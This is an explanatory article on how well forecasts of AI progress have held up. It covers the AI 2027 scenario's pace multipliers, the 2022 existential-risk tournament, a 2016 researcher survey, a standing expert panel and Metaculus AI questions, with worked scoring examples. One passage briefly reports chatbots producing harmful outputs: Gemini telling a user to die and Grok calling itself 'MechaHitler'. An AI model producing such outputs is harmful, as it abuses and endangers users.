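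OpenAI's valuation gives a rough example. It was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the story, the leading company reaches $500 billion in June, about two months later. OpenAI reached that figure in October, after about six months, so the multiplier is 2/6, or 0.33. Lifland gives the project's own figure as 44%, so it must have used somewhat different dates or a different method. Converting everything into time lets the same scale work for dollars, test scores and computing power.

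The multiplier can also be used to adjust the dates for the rest of the scenario. The final stage, from automated coding to superintelligence, runs from January to December 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the speed, it would run from 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. The AI Futures Project got the same dates, then changed them to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because it expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

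This only works if the multiplier stays about the same, but progress in the scenario speeds up over time. A forecaster could get good early grades for being right about the slow early part and still be wrong about whether the acceleration will ever come.

### Why 65% and not 84%

The February grades covered 15 quantitative predictions, and the overall result depended on the averaging method. Averaging within each category first and then combining the categories put actual progress at 58–66% of the scenario's pace. Weighting each prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

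The gap arises because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Suppose those seven averaged 0.9 and the other eight, divided evenly among four categories, averaged 0.6. The average would be (7 × 0.9 + 8 × 0.6)/15 = 0.74 over all 15 predictions and (0.9 + 4 × 0.6)/5 = 0.66 over the five categories. These inputs are invented, but they give results close to the real ones.

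The AI Futures Project preferred the category figure because it considers computing power less important than what AI systems can do with it. The category figure is also statistically preferable, because a company that builds data centres faster than expected will probably beat several of the computing predictions at once. If the correlation between the seven results were 0.7, they would be worth about 1.3 independent predictions by the formula for effective sample size, so counting them as one category is more accurate than counting them as seven.

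The drawback of averaging by category is that a category with a single weak measurement counts as much as one with seven good ones. In February the worst result was for *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software research, which came out at 17% of the predicted pace. Raising it to 100% would add 17 points to an average of five categories but less than six to an average of 15 predictions. Uplift is also the only one of these measures that Lifland describes as an educated guess, because nobody can observe it directly.

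The individual results varied widely. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI systems fix real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue reached an annual rate of about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. The authors thought that no company had trained a model substantially larger than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, but they could not rule it out because companies reveal so little about training.

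### A wrong graph and a lower starting point

Two of the February results are hard to interpret because the authors had changed their minds about the forecast. The first concerns time horizons, a measure published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. An AI system has an 80% time horizon of one hour if it succeeds 80% of the time at coding tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The AI Futures Project had published a graph of how it expected this measure to grow, but the graph contained an error. Progress was 0.66 times the pace shown on the graph, but 1.04 times the pace of a typical curve from the authors' actual model.

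Which figure is fairer depends on what the grade is for. The graph misled anyone who used it to make plans in 2025, so 0.66 is the right result for them. For judging whether the authors understood the trend, 1.04 is the better figure, provided the corrected curve comes from the old model and not from hindsight. The AI Futures Project reported both. If time horizons were the only item in one of five categories, the choice would change the overall average by almost eight percentage points.

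Uplift had the opposite problem. When the authors wrote the scenario, they thought AI was speeding up research more than they now believe it was. METR then ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took longer when allowed to use AI, and the authors lowered their estimate for early 2025. As a result, their estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the start of the year.

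For example, suppose they had expected uplift to rise from 1.3 to 1.5 during the year and now think it rose from 1.1 to 1.3. The increase matches their prediction, but measured from the original starting point, progress is zero. Kokotajlo and Lifland have argued that this makes 17% a misleadingly harsh result, because the slope was about right. But the level matters too, because AI in the scenario leads to superintelligence by speeding up research, so a smaller speed-up means a later date. It would be clearer to grade the starting point separately from the change, since the error in the starting point was a mistake about the present rather than a failed forecast.

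### Grading the prose

The authors quoted most of the remaining text on 2025 and commented after each passage, with remarks such as "This seems correct" or "This seems fairly accurate". They concluded that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace, but they didn't count them, so nobody can work out a hit rate.

The authors graded some of their predictions generously. They had predicted that coding agents would take instructions through the workplace chat programs Slack and Teams. They did not see this happening especially often, but marked the prediction correct in spirit because people were using agents more independently. Three paragraphs about how companies train models and write rules for their behaviour were, as the authors acknowledged, already true when the scenario came out, so a forecast of "nothing changes" would have been right about them too.

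They graded other predictions more strictly. The scenario gives OpenBrain a three-to-nine-month lead over its competitors, but they estimated the real lead at two months at most. They had also predicted that AI products would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". A footnote in the scenario excluded behaviour that users had deliberately provoked, and the Grok incident was only partly provoked, so they left the prediction undecided.

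Readers found problems with several of the marks. One asked how the authors could grade a lead of up to two months without naming the company that was ahead. The same reader had taken "frequently updated" to mean that models would learn from the news every day or week, and would have given the prediction a B or B minus. Kokotajlo replied that the scenario doesn't describe that kind of learning until 2027. He agreed with the reader that the scenario has companies keeping their best models to themselves for longer than they really do, and said he had forgotten to mention it.

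Another reader raised a more serious objection. Many of the passages for late 2025 describe Agent-1, a fictional model that, according to the project's own graph, can complete coding tasks lasting between a week and a month. No real model could do that at the end of 2025, so the reader asked how predictions about Agent-1 could be mostly correct if it did not exist yet. A grader could answer that each sentence is judged separately, so "it's good at hacking" is true if the best real model is good at hacking. But that gives the scenario credit for the details around an event that hadn't happened.

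The grade for biological weapons depended on how graders interpreted companies' announcements. The authors considered the scenario on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had both moved their models into higher risk categories. A third reader objected that Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out needing the stricter category, and that the evidence was mostly about help for novices.

### An outside tracker and a second round of marks

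An AI consultant in Hamburg with no connection to the authors has been following 53 predictions from the scenario. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), posted on LessWrong in April 2026, sorts them into six groups:

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The tracker's total for the first three groups is 27 out of 53, or 51%. Leaving out the nine predictions that nobody can test yet raises this to 61%. Also leaving out the "emerging" ones, on the grounds that they have no clear verdict, raises it to 87%. None of these percentages is a hit rate, because "on track" only predicts that a forecast will come true, and the tracker has no category for "wrong". The SWE-bench prediction missed its mid-2025 deadline, but the worst status it can have is "behind".

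The tracker also isn't a fully independent check. Its author personally approves every status change, but uses AI agents to collect the evidence and, where possible, compares the results with the AI Futures Project's own grades.

The tracker's author sees one main pattern, that risks are arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to cause them. Most capability predictions were behind schedule, but Anthropic had reported that a model called Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown software flaws by itself, which the scenario places in early 2027. Finding flaws is itself a capability, though, so the pattern would be weaker if the tracker grouped this result with SWE-bench instead of with security.

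Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) graded their project's scenario again in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and put progress at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace. This range isn't directly comparable with the earlier 65% because they had changed the list of predictions. They dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the SWE-bench one, and the computing predictions for late 2025. They also split uplift into separate figures for public and internal systems. Measuring how much progress sped up between February and August would require a grade on the predictions common to both lists.

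Their biggest quantitative error in August was on how prominent AI would be in the public's mind. The survey they had chosen to measure this showed no increase. They thought AI had obviously become more prominent, and wondered whether they had picked the wrong survey. They also marked most of the section "China Wakes Up" as a miss, because China did not appear to have merged its AI projects by mid-2026.

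Small changes in the grade shift the projected dates considerably. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives Kokotajlo's calculation that a pace of 75% would bring an *automated coder* in mid-2027, while 60% would bring it in early 2028. An automated coder is an AI system so good that a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo moved his own forecast a month earlier to account for the 75% figure.

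### Three months later

In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. On that measure, the real world was five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

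Everyone who wrote the update now thinks a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define a superhuman AI researcher as AI so capable that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

Their forecasts had already moved a long way in both directions. According to FutureSearch, a company that helped write the scenario's timeline forecast, Kokotajlo's median date had slipped to late 2029 and Lifland's to early 2032 by January 2026. In April, about two months after the 65% grade, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder to mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027.

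The February grade could have described 2025 accurately and still been a poor guide to 2026. It measured mainly computing power, revenue and test scores, while the scenario's central claim is that AI will accelerate AI research. Uplift, the item closest to that claim, had the worst result in February. METR's estimate shows how quickly a multiplier can change when the thing being measured is accelerating, but it doesn't show that the 17% was wrong, because it concerns a related but broader quantity at a single company.

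Less dramatic items can change quickly too. A few months after February, Lifland thought valuations were about on schedule, up from 44%. Private companies' valuations jump when they raise money, so the result depends heavily on whether the grader looks before or after a funding round.

The November estimate can also be used to score a probability, which is rarely possible. In August, even the most aggressive version of the authors' model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. If METR is right, the log penalty is at least 3.2, compared with 0.69 for someone who said 50%. If the true speed-up is near the bottom of METR's range, the event didn't happen and the model's forecast scores well.

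Other writers doubt that reality has overtaken the scenario. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares it with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, AI in the scenario can finish tasks more than 100 times as long as those it finishes at either company. Yet this item scored 1.04 in February. That score relies on METR's standard test suite, while Naam's data come from messier real work. The project's graph was a forecast of METR's measure, so METR was the right source for the grade. But if success on METR's tasks doesn't carry over to real research, the scenario could keep scoring well on this item even though the events it describes don't happen.

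Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that the authors were right to shorten their forecasts but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people are overreacting and thinks many of them should have changed their minds months earlier.

### Can a scenario be wrong if its authors expected something else?

The introduction to *AI 2027* calls the story the team's "best guess". On the day it came out, however, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained that the team did not really expect things to move so fast. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already moved from 2027 to 2028, and other members of the team, including the blog's author, Scott Alexander, had later medians. Alexander suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was about a 20% chance that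 events would move at least that fast.

AI 2027 kept the year 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's single most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. A forecaster's most likely year can be earlier than their median. For example, someone might give 15% to the years before 2027, 25% to 2027, 18% to 2028 and the rest to later years. Their most likely year is 2027, but the cumulative probability doesn't pass 50% until 2028, the median, and they think there is a 75% chance that 2027 is wrong.

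This makes the scenario hard to refute. When *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a sceptic's rival forecast, argued that progress would be slower, someone replied below the post that everyone who wrote the scenario agreed that timelines were longer than 2027. But if superintelligence arrives in 2027, many people will remember that *AI 2027* predicted it. Treating the scenario as a forecast only when it comes true would be the same mistake as counting only Kurzweil's successes.

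A fairer method is to score the 20% forecast. If the scenario's leap happens on time, a forecaster who said 20% gets a log penalty of 1.61, compared with 3.00 for one who said 5% and 0.51 for one who said 60%. If it doesn't happen on time, the penalties are 0.22, 0.05 and 0.92 respectively. AI 2027 would therefore deserve more credit than the sceptics if the leap happened on time, but less than someone who had expected it. If the leap didn't happen on time, the story would be wrong, but the 20% forecast would still score fairly well. However, Alexander offered the 20% only as a loose description, so a grader would have to decide whether to hold the whole team to it.

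The nearer parts of AI 2027 are easier to judge because its authors have less reason to say they expected something else. AI 2027 predicted that at the end of 2026, AI would be speeding up software research by a factor of 1.9 and the leading company would be earning $55 billion a year.

Their August forecasts can be scored without any such argument because they include percentiles. Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance that the automated coder would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030. Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070. The interval score, measured in years, gives Kokotajlo's range a penalty of 3.25 points if it contains the true date and Lifland's a penalty of about 43. If the automated coder arrived in April 2031, a year after Kokotajlo's range ends, his penalty would rise to 13.25, still much lower than Lifland's. Lifland would score better only if the automated coder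 arrived in about the spring of 2034 or later. Both forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible, so a government ban or an agreed pause would probably void them.

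## Expert panels scored years later

Surveys and tournaments, unlike scenarios, put the same questions to dozens or hundreds of people and ask for numbers, so graders can compare groups fairly and use proper scoring rules. The drawback is that graders have to wait for the outcomes. Three such projects now have results on AI: a 2022 tournament, a 2016 survey of AI researchers, and a panel that began in 2025.

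### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran this tournament from June to October 2022. It brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on threats to humanity, such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute wanted to know whether people who disagreed about these threats could change each other's minds, and whether good short-term forecasters tend to hold particular views about the distant future.

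*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Later, the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for a second debate and another round of forecasts. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. Few people changed their minds, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. In comments below the announcement, several participants said the debate was hard work. One recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply and having forgotten the question by then.

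The experts were unrepresentative of their fields. According to the full report, 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which human extinction is a major concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out.

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could grade 38 (22%) of the tournament's 172 questions. They concerned bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI.

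### Measuring accuracy in standard deviations

Some of the 38 answers were in dollars per kilogram and others in tonnes of carbon dioxide or percentages, so the institute couldn't average the errors directly. It reported accuracy in standard deviations, the same units as the standardised Brier score. If the average penalty on a question is 0.20 and the standard deviation is 0.10, someone with a penalty of 0.10 is one standard deviation better than average, whatever the original units were.

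The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives three main comparisons. The percentiles assume that scores follow a bell curve:

| Comparison | Gap in standard deviations | Equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate group of participants against the least accurate | 0.18 | 57th percentile against 50th |
| Educated members of the public against the median participant | −1.82 | 3rd percentile against 50th |
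| Median of everyone's forecasts against an individual's | about 1 | 84th percentile against 50th |

The 0.18 gap was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate.

Neither did well against simple baselines. Individual forecasters failed to beat forecasts of no change or forecasts that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

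Combining the forecasts helped a lot. There was weak evidence that the median forecast beat "no change", though it did not beat the trend. The arithmetic behind this is easiest to see with the mean. If n people give probabilities pᵢ for a claim with outcome x, and p̄ is their average, then

(1/n) Σ (pᵢ − x)² = (p̄ − x)² + (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − p̄)²

The left side is the average person's Brier penalty, and the first term on the right is the penalty for the average forecast. The last term is the spread of opinion, which can't be negative, so the average forecast is never worse than the average forecaster. The median forecast usually isn't worse either, but it can be. Suppose three people say 10%, 20% and 60%. If the event doesn't happen, their average penalty is 0.14 and the median's is 0.04. If it does happen, their average penalty is 0.54 and the median's is 0.64, because the median doesn't depend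 on how far the third forecast is from the other two. The median therefore does poorly when the outlier is right, as outliers often were about AI.

### Four AI results that most participants thought unlikely

Three of the AI questions were about language models' scores on benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). The fourth was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. These are the probabilities that each group gave to what happened:

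| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.95 and a log score of about 3.8, while the experts had 0.84 and about 2.5. A 50% forecast would have scored 0.25 and 0.69, so both groups did badly on either rule. The two Brier scores differ little because both are close to the maximum of 1. The gap between the log scores is larger because it depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, and the experts gave the result nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did.

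The averages look worse than they are. The institute calculated these probabilities after seeing the results, and they appear to mean the chance of progress at least as fast as what happened. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, such probabilities would be spread evenly between 0 and 100%, so over many questions they should average about 50%.

How surprising the 9.7% average is depends on how closely the four questions are related, and all four depend on how fast language models improved. If the questions were unrelated, a calibrated forecaster would get results as lopsided as the superforecasters' less than 1% of the time, and results as lopsided as the experts' about 13% of the time. If they were perfectly correlated, they would amount to a single question, and an average as low as 9.7% would occur about one time in ten. With a correlation of 0.5, the four questions carry as much information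 as 1.6 independent ones. They are decent evidence that the superforecasters underestimated AI in those years, but almost no evidence about whether superforecasters generally underestimate it.

Experts were closer on all four, but superforecasters were closer on the climate questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts may therefore have done better on AI because they expected more progress from technology in general, which happened to be right for language models but wrong for hydrogen.

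The 38 graded questions were those of the 172 with known answers by mid-2025, so they were not a random sample. Most seem to have had deadlines that guaranteed an answer, but the Olympiad question was about which year AI would win, so it could be graded in 2025 only because AI had already won. If AI had failed, the question would still be open and the sceptics would not yet have any credit for their doubts. This biases the record towards cases where AI progressed faster than expected. Leaving the question out raises the averages to 12.2% and 30.0%, so it isn't responsible for the overall underestimate.

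### Does short-term accuracy show whom to trust about 2100?

The median expert in the tournament gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%, and the groups differed most on the risk from AI. The institute also compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

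The institute thinks short-term accuracy has so far provided limited evidence about whose long-term estimates are more credible. This is plausible, since forecasting the price of hydrogen in two years is very different from forecasting whether humanity will survive for 78. On this view, the superforecasters' estimate of 1% isn't enough reason to dismiss the experts' 6%, nor is the experts' better accuracy on four AI questions enough reason to believe it.

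The other reading is that the test was too weak to find a relationship. Luck affects a score based on 38 questions, especially when "no change" was a good answer to many of them, and a noisy measure makes correlations look smaller than they are:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the accuracy score)

Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences in skill. If it were 0.25, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15. With 169 people, the margin of error around zero is about 0.15 either way, so the institute would miss such a correlation about half the time. The participants were also similar in accuracy, which makes a correlation even harder to detect.

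The risk estimates may be noisy too. When the institute surveyed the public, people who had to state the risk of extinction as odds, such as one in a million, gave answers about six orders of magnitude lower than people who had to use percentages. Nobody had tested whether the format affected the tournament's participants, but an employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, thought it would have affected them less, because most of the experts had already thought about the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities.

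Even a strong correlation would have shown only that accurate short-term forecasters tend to hold one view of 2100. People would still have to assume that the forecasters' skill carries over to long-range questions. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe the basic difficulty as slow feedback combined with a lack of good proxies for long-run outcomes. For example, *Long range subjective probability* scores some forecasts from Tetlock's old study of political experts. They were made in 1988 and 1997, about national borders and the spread of nuclear weapons, and could not be fully graded until 2022. The researchers deliberately picked subjects that change slowly to give the forecasters a fair chance, but AI changes too quickly to give them one.

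The tournament also tested a quicker substitute, measuring how well participants could predict one another's forecasts. Those who did this best gave lower estimates for every kind of catastrophe. This result is hard to interpret, because a participant who predicted the others' AI forecasts perfectly and adopted them would have been as wrong about the Olympiad as everyone else.

More questions come due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on the dangers of AI, will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the superforecasters' log penalty will be 4.6 and the experts' 2.4. If he hasn't, the penalties will be 0.01 and 0.09. The experts' forecast therefore has a lower expected penalty if the true chance is above about 4%. The institute will also be able to check whether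 the people who were accurate about 2024 were accurate about 2030, which would be the first direct evidence from this group on whether skill lasts beyond a couple of years.

### Thirty-two milestones from 2016

In 2016 AI Impacts surveyed machine learning researchers about when AI would reach human level and when it would manage 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. The survey's main paper, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), pointed out that the researchers expected many of these milestones within a decade, so the outcomes would test how reliable the experts were.

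For each task, the researchers estimated how many years it would take to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. In February 2023, six and a half years after the survey, one analyst graded the median answers. He allowed a year for a lab to do the work, so he used the forecasts for five and a half years after the survey. He judged that ten of the tasks had been achieved, and estimated from the forecasts that the researchers had expected about nine.

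To get a probability for each task, he rounded down to the last percentage the researchers had given. If they put 10% at three years and 50% at ten, the forecast counted as 10%. His table of results gives these totals:

| Probability after rounding | Tasks | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | 24 | 6 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

The Brier score is 0.21, which beats the 0.25 for saying 50% every time and the 0.26 for saying 10% every time. But someone who had known only that 31% of the tasks would be achieved could have given every task that probability and also scored 0.21. The researchers had a good idea of the overall pace but little idea of which tasks would come first. According to the analyst, writing and coding progressed faster than the researchers expected, while games and robotics progressed more slowly.

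He thought rounding down had penalised the researchers unfairly. It seems to have made little difference, since drawing a straight line between the stated points gives 0.22 instead.

Several readers disputed his marks, and he changed two of them. He had counted the video game StarCraft as a success, but a reader pointed out that the question required beating the very best players, and DeepMind's system had beaten only 99.8% of players. He had counted explaining a game's moves as a failure until a reader described getting good explanations from ChatGPT and he tried it himself with Scrabble. Another task was to write Python code for a sorting method given only some examples and a description of a sorted list. Language models could write the code, but they had seen that method many times in training, so it was unclear whether they had been "given only" the examples. For translation, part of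 his evidence was that three bilingual friends thought they translated better than AI.

Each task in the 10% group that changes from failure to success adds 0.025 to the score. An AI model released just after his cut-off could probably write a good school essay, and counting it would have raised the score to 0.24. He was 90% confident that the true number of achievements was between seven and 15. If it was 15, and the extra five were all in the 10% group, the score would be 0.34, worse than the 0.25 from giving every task a 50% chance. If it was seven, and the three wrongly counted as achievements were all in that group, the score would be 0.14.

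These predictions are hard to score partly because nobody can observe whether AI could have done a task that no one seriously tried. The researchers gave even odds that AI would beat people at Angry Birds within four years. The analyst had to mark this as a failure, although he suspected that no lab had seriously tried.

He also tested whether the researchers' predicted dates were consistently too early or too late by shifting them all. Multiplying every predicted wait by 1.5 worsened the score to 0.26, and dividing it by 1.5 worsened the score to 0.29. But his published table gives only about 0.25 for the earlier dates, so the evidence against them is weaker than he thought.

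There are two more reasons to be careful with this result. First, the survey also gave some researchers a number of years and asked for the probability, which tends to produce later dates than asking for the year. Researchers gave even odds of an AI hit song within ten years when asked for a date, but only a 27.5% chance within ten years when asked for a probability. Nobody knows yet how the probability answers would score. Second, when AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, researchers put several milestones about five years away that ChatGPT reached within months, and one reader concluded that the earlier group had been lucky. By August 2026, the dates at which the 2016 group gave even odds had passed for 28 of the 32 tasks, so a new grading would be a much better test than the first one.

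### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel every month, which should produce forecasts that can be scored sooner. The panel's 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and staff of AI companies (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The panel started in June 2025, and most of its forecasts are for 2030 or 2040.

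There is no complete grading yet. The fullest check so far comes from a panel member, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The table combines his figures with the institute's:

| Question | Typical forecast | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on hard LiveCodeBench Pro programming problems | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | at least 33% around the end of 2025 |
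| Longest software task done with 80% reliability | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
| Share of work assisted by generative AI | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves, or helps substantially to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem | 60% chance by 2040 | OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026 |

Nearly all of these forecasts were too slow, some by a large amount. But the table includes targets for 2030 and 2040 that AI has already reached, and forecasts for those years can't be scored as too fast yet. The questions also overlap, since several measure how good the best models are at mathematics and code.

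The forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro were much too low, but the score of 33% also needs careful interpretation. It came from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which solved five of 15 problems, according to a comment below the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The previous top four models had solved one problem each and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 solved only two more than that combined total, so the jump is smaller than the percentages suggest. The benchmark's problems also change over time, and the forecasting question uses the best score on any set, which makes a high result more likely. Todd gives a score of 53% for the end of 2025, presumably on a different set of problems.

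The question on work gave panelists a baseline of 2% of working hours assisted by generative AI in late 2024, but the economists behind that figure later revised it to between 1.6% and 6.6%. The 5.7% for the end of 2025 lies inside that range, so part of the apparent growth may reflect a baseline that was too low.

The Millennium Prize forecast can be scored because OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven prize problems in mathematics, each worth a million dollars. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. If that counts as a yes, the median expert's 60% earns a decent Brier score of 0.16 and a log score of 0.51. But the question's deadline was 2040, and the solution came after about a year. Todd had given a 7% chance that it would happen by December 2027, which scores 0.86 and 2.7. A panelist could easily have held both views, so the score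 for 2040 doesn't show that the experts expected a solution this soon. In a separate survey from December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind.

Revenue forecasts were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies were at $100 billion by July. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion may turn out to be too high. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on economic growth or employment by now.

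In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a first-round question about how important AI will be in 2040, on a ten-point scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superforecasters now expect AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the experts do, although in 2022 they were more sceptical than the experts on every AI question above.

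The institute wants to identify the panelists who were most accurate on benchmarks such as LiveCodeBench Pro and see what they believe about other topics. Accuracy and long-term views were unrelated in the 2022 tournament, but they will probably be related in this panel, whether or not forecasting skill carries over to other topics. The most accurate forecasters on these benchmarks will mostly be those who expected fast progress, and people who expected fast progress by 2026 usually expect much more by 2040. To separate foresight from general optimism about AI, the institute would need to score the panelists on questions where the optimists were wrong.

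## Metaculus's record on AI questions and why analysts read it differently

Anyone can answer a question on Metaculus and change their answer as often as they like until the question closes, whereas expert panels usually answer each question once or twice. Between 2021 and 2023, analysts published at least five checks of the site's record on AI. One found the forecasts close to random and another found them much better than random, although the two used overlapping data.

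### How the site combines forecasts

Any logged-in user can propose a question, and moderators edit the ones they accept. Users answer binary questions with a probability, and numerical and date questions with a probability distribution, which they draw with sliders over a range set in the question.

The community prediction is the median of users' current forecasts, with more weight on recent ones. Metaculus hides it for a while after a question opens so that the first few users don't sway everyone else. In an example from the site's help pages, three users predict 80%, 60% and 20%, so the community prediction is 60%. When the second user withdraws, it falls to 50%, although nobody has changed their mind. Until November 2024 the site also maintained a separate "Metaculus Prediction", which gave more weight to users with good records and then *extremised* the result, or moved it further from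 50%.

Only administrators can resolve questions. Since April 2023 they have distinguished "ambiguous" questions, where nobody can establish what happened, from "annulled" ones, where the facts are clear but the question did not allow for them. Neither kind gets a score.

### A forecast that moves from 30% to 95%

Suppose forecasters have 100 days to predict whether an AI system will score at least 90% on a certain test by the end of the year. The community forecast is 30% for the first 60 days. A company then announces a new model, and the forecast rises to 70% for the next 30 days. It is 95% for the last ten days, because the company has published a score of 91% and only the official confirmation is missing. The question resolves "yes".

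| When the forecast is scored | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| At opening (30%) | 0.49 | 1.20 |
| At close (95%) | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| Averaged over time | 0.32 | 0.83 |

The averaged Brier score is 0.6 × 0.49 + 0.3 × 0.09 + 0.1 × 0.0025, or about 0.32. That is worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% throughout, although the score at close is nearly perfect. The opening score measures foresight, the closing score mostly reflects that the community reads the news, and the average is the score to expect when consulting the site at a random moment.

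Metaculus averages its users' scores over time because it wants them to keep their forecasts up to date. Its *baseline score* is a log score rescaled so that a forecast of 50% earns zero and certainty in the right answer earns 100. The example would earn −74 at opening, +93 at close and −20 on average.

If a question resolves before its scheduled close, the remaining days count as zeros in a forecaster's score. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains why using the question of whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030, which only a "yes" can end early. Without the zeros, users could gain by forecasting nearly 100% at first and lowering their forecasts later, whatever they believed. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) demonstrates with just 35 of 2,018 Metaculus questions that early resolutions can also distort a calibration check.

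### Eleven events out of forty-one

Charles Dillon, a volunteer for Rethink Priorities, published the first of the five analyses, *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions*, in July 2021. He graded 41 binary questions, 16 numerical ones and seven about dates, using the community prediction a quarter of the way through each question's life, before the answer could become obvious.

On the binary questions the Brier score was 0.203, almost exactly the score expected if the probabilities were perfectly calibrated. But the community expected about 17 of the 41 developments to happen, and only 11 did. Dillon calculated a 2.5% chance of 11 or fewer if the probabilities were right and the questions were unrelated. He considered this weak evidence that forecasters expected too much progress, since AI questions are related and one slow year could have produced most of the misses. Most of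 the questions also covered short periods, with a median of 77 days.

Progress was faster than forecast on eight of the 16 numerical questions and slower on the other eight. However, only two outcomes fell inside the range the community gave a 50% chance. If the questions were unrelated, a calibrated community would do that badly about 0.2% of the time, so the Metaculus community was almost certainly overconfident. Some of the misses had little to do with AI research. Cryptocurrency miners drove up the price of graphics chips, for example, and on some tests nobody seemed to have tried for a better score.

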